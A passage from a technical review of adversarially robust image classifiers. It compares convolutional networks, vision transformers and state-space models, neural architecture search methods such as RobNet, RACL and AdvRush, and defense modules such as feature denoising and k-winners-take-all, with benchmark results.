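Even with these lessons, the ranking depended on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 reached 49.0% under AutoAttack, while Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, reached 44.0%. On Imagenette, Swin-T led by 71.8% to 61.0%. Swin computes attention within local windows and lowers the resolution in stages, which suits large photographs better than CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images. The transformers had the improved recipe and the convolutional networks a default one, so ResNet-50's lead on CIFAR-10 is more convincing than Swin-T's lead on Imagenette.

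### A recipe with less augmentation

Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, removed strong augmentation altogether. Their main network was XCiT-S12, a hybrid that combines convolutions with a form of attention between channels instead of patches. They changed the usual transformer recipe one step at a time on ImageNet:

| Training recipe | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
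|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| + perturbation budget raised gradually over 10 epochs | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| + weak augmentation only | 71.70% | 38.78% |
| + weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.05 | 72.34% | 41.78% |

The light recipe added 13 points without changing the architecture. In ordinary training, the same changes lowered clean accuracy from 80.5% to 79.0%, so a recipe tuned on clean images does not transfer well to adversarial training. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that with the light recipe, attacks with few steps were more effective against the network during training, which may be why the network ended up more robust.

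The light recipe helped a convolutional network even more. ConvNeXt-T failed to train with the usual recipe but reached 44.4% with the light one. That was better than XCiT-S12 and DeiT-S, which reached 37.9%, although ConvNeXt-T is slightly larger, with 29 million parameters. Evidently, a modern network can be hard to train adversarially even without attention.

The largest hybrid, XCiT-L12, needed a stronger training attack. After one-step training, it was more accurate than the smaller XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD (52.2% vs. 51.5%) but less accurate under the first attack in AutoAttack (46.1% vs. 47.6%), a problem that PGD alone would not have revealed. Two-step training raised XCiT-L12's accuracy under the full AutoAttack from 43.8% to 47.6%.

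### ConvNeXt and ViT at equal size

Singh and colleagues compared ConvNeXt-T with ViT-S on ImageNet. Both models need about 4.5 billion FLOPs per image. The standard ViT stem cuts the image into 16×16 patches, and the ConvNeXt stem cuts it into 4×4 patches. They also tried a convolutional stem, which shrinks the image in several steps with small overlapping filters. This stem has four 3×3 convolutions with stride 2 in ViT-S and two in ConvNeXt-T, each followed by layer normalization and GELU. It adds 8% to the computation in ViT-S and 3% in ConvNeXt-T.

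They trained all four networks with a two-step attack and improved the recipe in stages. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Training recipe | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | ViT-S | ViT-S, convolutional stem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, 50 epochs | 37.1% | 37.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| + weights pretrained on clean images | 41.6% | 42.2% | 39.1% | 44.3% |
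| + heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 47.5% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| + 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

With convolutional stems, ConvNeXt leads the transformer by 3.2 points in the first row, trails by 2.1 in the second, and leads again by 3.5 and 1.4 in the last two. A researcher who stopped at the second row would have concluded that the transformer was more robust. The full recipe improves these two networks by 12 to 14 points, roughly nine times the final gap between them.

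The table also shows that part of the disagreement over augmentation comes from differences in initialization and training length. Heavy augmentation made ConvNeXt training fail when the network started from random weights but helped when it started from pretrained weights. ViT-S gained almost nothing from it in 50 epochs and needed the longer schedule to benefit.

Under the full recipe, the convolutional stem added 4.1 points to ViT-S but only 0.9 to ConvNeXt-T. No pretrained weights existed for networks with the new stem, so Singh's team gave them another 100 epochs of clean training. That extra training cannot explain the whole benefit, because the stem also added 2.6 points to ViT-S when training started from random weights.

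### Robustness to other norms

The stem made a much larger difference against types of perturbation not used in training. Under the ℓ2 attack, it raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-T from 38.0% to 48.4% and that of ViT-S from 37.5% to 50.4%. Under the ℓ1 attack, both networks gained 10 to 12 points.

Overlap between patches does not seem to be the reason, although the stem tests in ResNets had pointed to overlap or higher resolution as the source of gains under ℓ∞ attacks. Singh's team tried several stems in ConvNeXt-T, starting from its pretrained weights:

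| Stem | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 patches, no overlap | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| One 7×7 convolution, stride 4 | 46.6% | 38.4% | 17.6% |
| 7×7 then 3×3, both with stride 2 | 47.6% | 38.8% | 18.7% |
| 5×5 then 3×3, both with stride 2 | 47.4% | 44.2% | 21.2% |
| 3×3 then 3×3, both with stride 2 | 46.2% | 47.8% | 27.7% |

The large overlapping filters barely changed ℓ2 robustness, while smaller filters in the first layer raised it sharply. The difference between the last two rows disappeared when the networks were pretrained on clean data with their new stems already in place. It is not yet known why smaller first-layer filters help.

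Among larger networks, the better choice depends on the expected attack. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B both have just under 90 million parameters. With 250 epochs of training and convolutional stems, ConvNeXt-B reached 56.1% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack and ViT-B reached 54.7%. ViT-B led by 56.3% to 49.1% under the ℓ2 attack and by 32.1% to 23.3% under the ℓ1 attack. A defender who cannot predict the type of attack has good reason to prefer the transformer, despite its slightly lower accuracy on the standard ℓ∞ benchmark.

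### The strongest ImageNet networks

Later ImageNet results have not settled which architecture is more robust. Singh and colleagues also evaluated two networks that another group had trained for 300 epochs against a three-step attack. The transformer, Swin-B, reached 56.2%, and the convolutional network, ConvNeXt-B, reached 55.8%. The test used 5,000 images, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the 0.4-point difference is too small to separate them.

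Test resolution can matter as much as architecture. When Singh's team enlarged the test images from 224 to 256 pixels without retraining, ConvNeXt-B rose from 56.1% to 57.3% and ViT-B from 54.7% to 55.8%. In 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin trained another modern convolutional network on ImageNet, which reached 56.4%.

Researchers still use both convolutional networks and vision transformers. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) uses four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers in its main tests: the convolutional ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-L.

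### CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images

On CIFAR-10, transformers trailed convolutional networks until Juntao Wu and colleagues trained them on 50 million generated images. They used the same images as Wang and colleagues had used for WRN-70-16, with the TRADES loss and ten attack steps:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
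| WRN-70-16 | 267 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 85 | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 302 | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The last network is 4.3 points more robust than WRN-70-16. Switching to ViT-B/2 accounts for 0.6 of those points, and the larger transformer for 0.9. The other 2.8, almost two-thirds of the gain, come from training for five times as many epochs.

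This division depends on the order of the steps. ViT-B/2 was not trained for 10,000 epochs, so nobody knows whether the larger transformer benefits more from long training. No WRN-70-16 has been trained for 10,000 epochs on the same images either.

Part of the 0.6-point gain from switching to ViT-B/2 comes from tuning. WideResNets do best with a TRADES weight of 5, but ViT-B/2 did best with 3. Juntao Wu's team also gave it stronger label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the correct class to the others. With the WideResNet values for both settings, ViT-B/2 reached 71.07% robust accuracy, which reduces its lead to 0.4 points. Its clean accuracy fell to 93.0%, slightly below that of WRN-70-16. The team compared these settings on the test set, which slightly inflates the best setting's result.

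ViT-B/2 is more efficient than WRN-70-16, with less than a third of the parameters and 21.9 billion FLOPs per image instead of 38.8 billion. WRN-82-8 is a fairer comparison, since it reached 71.6% with the same training compute as WRN-70-16. That compute would train ViT-B/2 for about 3,550 epochs, and interpolating between its two results gives roughly 71.9%. At equal compute, the transformer would therefore lead by about 0.3 points, even though WRN-82-8 had more varied generated images.

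Among the largest networks, ViT-L/2 beat the 73.71% WideResNet by 1.3 points after the same 500 million image presentations. It has fewer parameters but, judging by the layer sizes, needs about 1.5 times as much computation per image. Among WideResNets, seven times as much training compute added three points, so the extra computation might explain around 0.6 points of the lead. The transformer's remaining advantage is more credible because the WideResNet was trained on better generated images, but the two networks also differed in their optimizer and loss settings.

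On CIFAR-100, ViT-B/2 and WRN-70-16 were level under AutoAttack, at 42.7%, after 2,000 epochs each. The transformer's clean accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

### The optimizer and the need for data

Juntao Wu and colleagues used the Lion optimizer instead of SGD, the usual choice for WideResNets. To check whether Lion explained their results, they also used it to train a WRN-28-10, halving the learning rate and doubling the weight decay to keep training stable. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 67.4%, compared with 67.3% with SGD. Lion alone therefore does not make a WideResNet competitive, at least at this size.

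The reverse test, training ViT-B/2 with SGD, is less informative because the team took the learning rate from the WideResNet recipe. Clean accuracy was only 75.1%. Mo and colleagues had found SGD better than AdamW for ViT-B on CIFAR-10, by 49.1% to 46.8%, but their network started from pretrained weights, while Juntao Wu's team appear to have started from random ones. DeiT-S also did worse with SGD in Bai's experiments, which didn't use pretraining. An adaptive optimizer may matter mostly at the beginning of training, before the attention layers have learned anything useful.

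The transformer needed generated images to do well. In a shorter test of 1,000 epochs, ViT-B/2 reached 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD with real images alone and 73.8% when 90% of the images were generated. Juntao Wu's team take this as evidence that transformers need more data than WideResNets, which do best with 80% generated images. But ViT-B/2's accuracy differed by only 0.25 points between 80% and 90%, and WRN-28-10 also improved greatly with generated images and longer training, so these results don't show that the transformer gains more from extra data than a WideResNet does.

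### A theory of harmless overfitting

In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that overfitting does not always harm a transformer. They study a simplified network with one attention layer and a fixed linear output. Each artificial image has several patches, one of which contains a signal vector μ that depends on the class, while the others contain only random noise of standard deviation σ.

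When the signal is strong enough for the number of training images, the network can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data. If an attack can move each patch by a distance τ, the robust test error is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where C is a constant. This is a simplified form of the bound that Jiaming Zhang's team derive. In effect, the attack shortens the signal by τ.

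The attack size τ also determines whether attention learns to pick out the signal patch. When τ is small, it does, and training proceeds much as it would on clean images. When τ is moderate, the perturbations cancel the difference between signal and noise that attention would learn from, so the attention weights stay nearly equal and the network behaves like a linear model. It can still generalize, but it needs a stronger signal and more training steps. When τ is larger than the signal, the guarantee no longer applies.

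The theory's assumptions are far from practice. Ignoring constant factors, each patch must contain more values than the square of the number of training images, which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10, whereas a 2×2 colour patch contains 12. Zhang and colleagues report that experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet agree with the theory. But similar theorems exist for linear models and two-layer networks, so harmless overfitting is no particular reason to prefer transformers.

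### State-space models

State-space models are a newer alternative to attention. They read an image as a sequence and update a hidden state at each step, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the sequence. Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, trained five designs on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. Mega is the only one that includes attention. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint:

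| Design | Plain PGD training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| S4 | 30.9% | 30.6% |
| DSS | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| S5 | 28.9% | 26.6% |
| Mamba | 33.1% | 29.9% |
| Mega | 25.8% | 37.5% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that attention improves the balance between clean and robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, this depends on the training method, since Mega ranked first with TRADES but last with plain PGD training. With plain PGD training, Mega's accuracy was 40.5% under ten-step PGD and almost 15 points lower under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking. Its PGD accuracy also fell to 30.7% by the end of training, which clearly shows robust overfitting.

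These networks had only four layers and read each image one pixel at a time, so their low scores don't show that larger state-space models would also do poorly. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) found VMamba, a model designed for images, more robust to attacks than transformers, although its advantage did not grow in proportion to its size. Qi's team point out that earlier work on VMamba had not examined adversarial training. The early studies that favored transformers had not examined it either, and the transformers' lead disappeared at the standard perturbation budget.

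## Automated search for robust architectures

People designed most of the networks compared so far. In neural architecture search, a program picks the network from a large set of candidates. Since 2019, several groups have used this method to look for networks that do well under adversarial training. At equal computation, the best of their networks is slightly more robust than a standard WideResNet but less robust than a good hand-designed one.

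### Candidates, search procedure and score

A search needs a set of candidate networks (the search space), a procedure for choosing which candidates to try, and a way of scoring them.

Most search spaces consist of cells, the small repeated graphs described earlier. A cell's nodes are feature maps, and each edge applies an operation, such as a convolution, pooling or a skip connection. In NAS-Bench-201, a standard test space, the cell has six edges with five possible operations each, one of which is to drop the edge. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, or 6,466 when equivalent cells are counted once. The space used by DARTS, a popular search method, is far larger, with eight operations and two kinds of cell, one of which lowers the resolution.

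The simplest procedure draws candidates at random. Local search starts from one candidate, tries its neighbours (cells that differ in one operation) and moves to the best. DARTS uses gradients. It trains one large network, the supernet, in which every edge computes a weighted mixture of all the operations:

$$\bar o(x)=\sum_{o}\frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'}e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\,o(x)$$

The program fits the ordinary weights on half of the training images and the architecture parameters α on the other half. It then keeps the operation with the largest α on each edge, and the researcher trains the resulting network from scratch.

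Scoring candidate architectures takes the most compute. The obvious score is robust accuracy after adversarial training, but even a seven-step attack makes each training run take several times as much compute. Yongtao Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, spent about 107,000 GPU hours training all 6,466 NAS-Bench-201 networks this way, on three datasets of small images with three random seeds each. Each run took about 1.8 hours and lasted only 50 epochs. At the same rate, scoring a space of 268 million cells, like the one in the next experiment, would take one GPU about 56,000 years.

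### RobNet: shared weights

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, avoided most of this computation by training a single supernet adversarially. Each of the 14 edges in their cell can have a convolution, a skip connection, both or neither, so 28 on-off switches describe a cell. For every batch of images, they switched off a random set of operations, ran a seven-step PGD attack on the remaining network and updated the weights still in use. Any candidate could then inherit its weights from the supernet.

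Guo's team drew 1,000 cells at random and gave each three more epochs of adversarial training. The cells' robust accuracy averaged 50.3%, with most close to that figure but many far below it. The team then fitted a linear classifier to distinguish the best 300 cells from the worst 300 using their 28 switches. It was 98.7% accurate on the cells used to fit it, and nearly all its weights were positive, so switching on almost any operation made a cell more likely to be in the robust group.

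The team concluded that dense connections make networks robust. In this search space, though, a denser cell usually has more convolutions and therefore more parameters. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because skip connections add no parameters and most of their weights must have been positive too. With a small or medium number of convolutions, placing them between consecutive nodes instead of on edges that jump over nodes also helped.

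In a second search, every cell in the network could be different. This space was too large to sample blindly, so Guo's team first filtered the candidates with a score that took little compute. For each cell, they multiplied every input channel by every output channel, averaged the products over the image, and measured how much these averages changed under attack. In a sample of 50 networks, those with larger changes in the deeper cells tended to have a larger gap between clean and robust accuracy. The team discarded candidates with large changes and fine-tuned the rest.

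RobNet-free, a network from this search with 5.5 million parameters, reached 52.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.1% for the 36-million-parameter WRN-28-10 in the same experiments. But that baseline was weak, since Shihua Huang and colleagues got 52.4% from WRN-28-10 with plain adversarial training. Guo's team also note that their RobNets are representative of what the search finds and not the best networks in the space.

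### RACL: a limit on the Lipschitz constant

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, scored candidates without any attack. Their method, RACL, limits an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the supernet:

$$\lambda\ \le\ C\prod_{k}\prod_{j}\sum_{i<j}\beta_{ij}\sum_{o}\alpha_o^{ij}\lambda_o$$

The products run over the cells k and the nodes j in each cell. β weights the edge from node i to node j, α weights the operations on that edge, and λₒ is the Lipschitz constant of operation o. This constant is 1 for a skip connection or max-pooling, 0 for a dropped edge, and the largest singular value of the weight matrix for a convolution.

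RACL draws α and β from log-normal distributions (a variable is log-normal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution). Products of independent log-normal variables are log-normal, and sums are approximately so, which makes the whole bound roughly log-normal. If its logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the bound stays below a target λ* with probability η when

$$\frac{\ln\lambda^*-\mu}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \Phi^{-1}(\eta)$$

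where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Dong's team set η to 0.9, so μ has to be at least 1.28 standard deviations below ln λ*. A choice of operations with uncertain weights raises σ and makes the constraint harder to meet.

After adversarial training, the RACL network reached 49.3% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 41.9% for PC-DARTS, the method RACL builds on, which searches for clean accuracy. It beat a RobNet with 5.7 million parameters by only 0.2 points, and the RobNet figures are identical to those Guo's team reported, so Dong's team probably did not retrain it. The result also depends on tuning. Under 10-step PGD, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 53.3% as η and the constraint strength changed, and the network that reached 49.3% uses the best combination.

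The bound may be a poor guide to robustness. Removing edges lowers it most, and replacing a convolution whose constant is above 1 with a skip connection also lowers it. In the DARTS space, however, Mok and colleagues found that robust cells generally had fewer skip connections and pooling operations and more separable convolutions, which filter each channel separately before mixing the channels.

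### AdvRush: a penalty on curvature

Mok and colleagues built AdvRush on the curvature of the loss as the image changes. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Between two networks with the same clean loss and the same gradient, an attack can usually do more damage to the one with the larger curvature. The theorem behind AdvRush links the worst-case loss to the largest eigenvalue of H, but only if the clean loss is constant and the gradient points nearly along the direction of greatest curvature.

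Computing H for every image would be too slow, so AdvRush compares the gradients at two points:

$$\min_\alpha\ L_{\text{val}}+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_xL(x+hz)-\nabla_xL(x)\big\|,\qquad z=\frac{\operatorname{sign}\nabla_xL(x)}{\|\operatorname{sign}\nabla_xL(x)\|}$$

L_val is the loss on the half of the images reserved for α, z is the direction a one-step attack would take, and h, set to 1.5, is the distance between the two points where the gradients are taken. If the loss surface is flat or has a constant slope, the two gradients are equal and the penalty is zero. The search runs for 50 epochs without the penalty, because the loss surface of an untrained supernet contains little useful information, and then for 10 epochs with γ = 0.01.

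Mok's team trained the resulting network and six others on CIFAR-10 with identical seven-step PGD training:

| Network | How it was chosen | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | By hand | 11.2 | 84.09% | 43.22% |
| DARTS | Search for clean accuracy | 3.3 | 85.17% | 46.79% |
| DenseNet-121 | By hand | 7.0 | 85.95% | 47.46% |
| RACL | Search with Lipschitz limit | 3.6 | 84.63% | 47.64% |
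| PDARTS | Search for clean accuracy | 3.4 | 85.37% | 48.52% |
| RobNet-free | Search for robust accuracy | 5.6 | 85.00% | 48.56% |
| AdvRush | Search with curvature penalty | 4.2 | 87.30% | 50.05% |

AdvRush leads by 1.5 points. Among the other architectures, searching for robustness made little difference. PDARTS, a refinement of DARTS whose search does not account for attacks, tied with RobNet-free and beat RACL. The order also changed with the training settings. When Mok and colleagues repeated the training with a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and tested with 20-step PGD, AdvRush was still first at 54.6%, but DARTS came second at 53.1%, ahead of RACL at 52.8% and RobNet-free at 50.4%.

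The penalty accounts for only part of AdvRush's lead over DARTS. With the original training settings, the standard DARTS network reached 50.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD. A DARTS search that ran for 60 epochs, as long as AdvRush but without the penalty, found a network that reached 52.0%, and AdvRush reached 53.1%. The two DARTS networks therefore differed by 1.5 percentage points, while the penalty added 1.1. Robust accuracy rose with the penalty weight γ, reaching 53.7% at ten times the default value, but clean accuracy fell to 83.0%.

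Mok's team also tried the more direct approach of fitting α to attacked images, but the resulting networks reached only 46% to 49% accuracy under the same attack. The team suspects that the search could not fit clean and attacked images in alternation. The cells it chose contained few separable convolutions, and the networks had at most 3 million parameters, so they may simply have been too small.

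### Proxy scores

A proxy score estimates robustness from a quick measurement on each candidate network. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) tested two such scores on all 6,466 NAS-Bench-201 networks, both with random weights and after ordinary training. One was the size of the network's Jacobian, which measures how fast the outputs change with the image. The other was the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Both scores predicted the robustness ranking well under the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and under stronger attacks with small perturbation budgets. They predicted it poorly at larger budgets, especially under the adaptive form of PGD from AutoAttack. This is a concern for methods like RACL and AdvRush, which rely on similar quantities, though the networks tested had no adversarial training.

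Yongtao Wu's team looked for a score suited to adversarial training and derived one from the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one image affects the output for another. For very wide networks trained only on attacked images, they prove that the robust error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{M^{2}\,y^{\top}\hat K_{2\rho}^{-1}y}{N}}$$

plus a small term that shrinks as N grows. Here N is the number of training examples, M is the number of layers and y is the list of labels. The matrix K̂ holds the kernel values between images attacked twice in a row, each time with budget ρ. The bound is small if even the smallest eigenvalue of K̂ is large.

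In tests on the trained networks, kernels computed from attacked images predicted robust accuracy notably better than kernels from clean images. One-step attacks were generally enough and worked better than PGD. But the practical score uses the overall size of the kernel matrix instead of its smallest eigenvalue. Large eigenvalues dominate that size, so the theorem only loosely supports the score.

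### What the exhaustive benchmarks show

Jung's team and Yongtao Wu's team evaluated the same 6,466 cells, so their results show whether a ranking from ordinary training holds under adversarial training. The table gives the rank correlation on CIFAR-10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The attacks used a budget of 8/255.

| Measured after ordinary training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
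|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| Accuracy under FGSM | 0.937 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.382 |

Accuracy under PGD, the most direct measure of robustness, is the worst predictor, probably because PGD at this budget reduces ordinarily trained networks to almost zero accuracy, so their ranking depends on tiny differences. Clean accuracy, which requires no attack, is an excellent predictor across the whole search space.

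Yongtao Wu's team notes that clean and robust rankings agree well for the worst cells but less well for the best ones, so the clean ranking is less useful when a search has to choose among the best. The space includes many cells with few or no convolutions, which do badly on every measure and raise the overall correlation.

The choice of attack also matters for the search. Jung's team ran a local search for accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 1/255. The networks it found averaged 69.1% accuracy under that attack, almost the best in the search space. Under adaptive PGD with the same budget, their accuracy was only 23.2%, while the best network in the space reached 54.0%.

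Both benchmarks favour chains of convolutions. Jung's team compared the 408 cells with exactly two 3×3 convolutions and no 1×1 ones, all with the same number of parameters, and measured average accuracies under attack from 21% to 40%. Most of the top 20 cells placed one convolution after the other. In the other benchmark, the ten best cells after adversarial training mostly had 3×3 convolutions on every edge but one, which usually had a skip connection. In the numbering used by Jung's team, that edge runs straight from the cell's input to its output. If both teams number the edges alike, the best cells found by the exhaustive search are close to residual blocks.

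### Searched and hand-designed networks at equal computation

The networks that RACL and AdvRush found are much smaller than the WideResNets common in adversarial training. For a fairer comparison, Shihua Huang's team enlarged them eight- or ninefold in parameters by repeating the cells more often and adding channels. They trained every network with TRADES for 100 epochs and averaged three runs:

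| Network | Parameters (millions) | Computation (billion FLOPs) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-large-v2 | 33.3 | 5.10 | 47.48% | 23.69% |
| RACL | 32.5 | 4.93 | 51.37% | 25.65% |
| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 | 5.20 | 51.66% | 25.26% |
| AdvRush | 32.6 | 4.97 | 52.90% | 25.27% |
| RobustResNet-A1 | 19.2 | 5.11 | 54.42% | 26.75% |

On CIFAR-10, RACL matches WRN-28-10, and AdvRush beats WRN-28-10 by 1.2 points, well beyond the variation between runs. AdvRush has no such advantage on CIFAR-100. RobustResNet-A1, the hand-designed network with redesigned blocks and stages, scores highest on both datasets with far fewer parameters.

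RobNet-large-v2 shows how much such rankings depend on the training recipe. Under 20-step PGD, it beat WRN-28-10 by 3.4 points in Guo's experiments but trailed it by 3.1 points here.

The comparison is biased towards RobustResNet-A1. Shihua Huang's team chose its blocks and stages after adversarially training more than 1,200 networks, mostly on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe as in this test. RACL and AdvRush selected their cells using much smaller networks and no adversarial training. The "hand-designed" network therefore came from a large, compute-intensive search directed by people.

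AdvRush compares more favorably with another hand-designed network. *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, the supplement to *Robust Principles*, reports 52.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for both AdvRush and Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-28-10 with TRADES. The redesigned network needs nearly twice as much computation, by the earlier estimate from layer sizes.

### The search space or the search

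Mok et al. partly attribute robustness to the DARTS search space, because its cells have many connections and reuse earlier features. Their results support this for small networks, where even the DARTS network chosen for clean accuracy beat the larger ResNet-18 by 3.6 points. At the size of WRN-28-10, the search space alone seems to help little, since RACL also uses it and did not improve on the WideResNet.

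Random search is the natural test of what a search procedure adds. Yongtao Wu's team gave each procedure 150 networks to evaluate in their benchmark and averaged 100 runs. The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, after adversarial training, for the network each procedure selected:

| Procedure | Selecting by clean accuracy | Selecting by PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 47.0% | 47.1% |
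| Evolution | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| Local search | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| Best network in the space | 48.2% | 48.2% |

Random search over 2.3% of the networks found one within about 1.1 points of the best. A better search procedure closed most of the remaining gap, and selecting networks by robust instead of clean accuracy added at most 0.3 points. These figures come from a small space of simple cells, so random search could fall further behind in a larger one. The DARTS results lack a comparison with random cells from the same space, enlarged to the size of WRN-28-10 and trained with TRADES. Without it, it is unclear how much of AdvRush's 1.2-point lead over WRN-28-10 comes from the search and how much from the space.

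Cell searches also leave out choices that matter. Peng and colleagues point out that they mostly optimize the wiring of a block and leave depth, width and activation functions to the researcher. Shihua Huang's team gained about 2 points over standard WideResNets just by redistributing depth and width, more than AdvRush gained from its wiring. Dingrong Wang and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to search over the depth and width of each stage rather than the wiring, which looks like a better use of the computation.

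## Modules proposed as built-in defenses

Architecture search rearranges ordinary operations such as convolutions and skip connections, while other researchers have added modules designed to resist attacks. These modules may filter noise out of the feature maps, limit which units can fire, imitate the primate visual system, or pull disturbed values back to a stable state. They usually did well in their original tests, but several lost their whole advantage against attacks designed for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) observes that most proposed defenses are soon shown not to work.

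### Filtering feature maps

A perturbation that is barely visible in an image can cause strong activity in parts of a feature map that contain nothing relevant. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, treated this activity as noise. Their denoising block replaces the features at each position with a weighted average over all positions:

$$y_i=\frac{1}{C(x)}\sum_{j}f(x_i,x_j)\,x_j$$

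Here xᵢ holds the channel values at position i, f gives more weight to positions with similar features, and C(x) normalizes the weights. A 1×1 convolution then processes the average, and a skip connection adds the result to the block's input. In the best version, the weights are the same as those in a transformer's attention layer.

Xie's team added four of these blocks to ResNet-152, one after each stage, and trained it on ImageNet images attacked with a budget of 16/255. As in Xie and Yuille's tests, the attack targeted one random wrong class. With the blocks, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 55.7% under 10-step PGD and from 39.2% to 42.6% under 2,000-step PGD.

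Extra parameters do not explain the gain. Blocks with the 1×1 convolution but no filter did worse than every filtered version, including those with the same number of parameters. Adding four ordinary residual blocks also helped less. But filtering alone was not enough. Without the 1×1 convolution, accuracy under 10-step PGD was 52.1%, slightly below the original network, and without the skip connection the network failed to train.

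Part of the gain reflects better classification in general, since clean accuracy also rose, from 62.3% to 65.3%. If the same proportion of correctly classified images had stayed correct under the 2,000-step attack, robust accuracy would have risen to 41.1%, and that increase would be a little over half of the measured gain. The blocks made no significant difference to ResNet-152's clean accuracy in ordinary training, so they seem to help specifically with adversarial training.

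The block is differentiable, so PGD can follow gradients through it. The attack had nearly stopped improving by 2,000 steps. An entry based on the method won a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, compared with 40.8% for the runner-up. These results are good evidence of a real gain, although the tests came before AutoAttack and the white-box tests used only targeted attacks.

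### How a module can hide the gradient

Suppose a loss rises by 3 for each unit of change in the input, and a module rounds the loss down to the nearest 0.001. The rounded loss is a staircase whose gradient is zero on every step and undefined at the edges, so PGD gets no direction from it. But the loss still rises at the same overall rate, and comparing its values at two points 0.03 apart recovers the slope to within about 1%.

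Saturating modules cause the same rounding problem as very large logits. At an input of 20, for example, the sigmoid function is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic gives a slope of exactly zero. A large enough change in the input could still move it back to the steep part of the function.

Masked gradients also harm adversarial training, which relies on gradient-based attacks. The network trains on perturbations far from the worst case and never learns to resist stronger ones.

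Athalye and colleagues used two techniques that have become standard in adaptive attacks. For modules with no useful gradient, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the module normally in the forward pass but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For random modules, they averaged the gradients over many random draws.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defenses from leading machine-learning conferences. Nearly all had already been tested against attacks described as adaptive, but the paper's attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of every one and showed that most added no robustness. The original evaluations had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. One defense included the function log(exp(y)), which should return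 y unchanged but made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing that function was enough to break the defense.

The 13 defenses were not a random sample, and many were not changes to the architecture. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the underlying ideas may have merit. But their results show that an evaluation can look thorough and still miss most adversarial examples.

### k-winners-take-all

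Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, removed useful gradients on purpose. Their activation function, k-WTA, takes all the outputs of a layer, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A layer with 64 channels of 32×32 pixels has 65,536 outputs. If it keeps 10% of them, k is 6,553. A tiny change in the image can push one unit out of this set and bring in another with almost the same value, v. The input to the next layer then jumps by v times the difference between the two units' outgoing weights. Xiao and colleagues proved that in a sufficiently wide layer with random weights, even small perturbations almost always change the set of winners.

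The network can still learn because its loss is an average over many images. A small weight update changes the winners for only a few of those images, so the average changes fairly smoothly.

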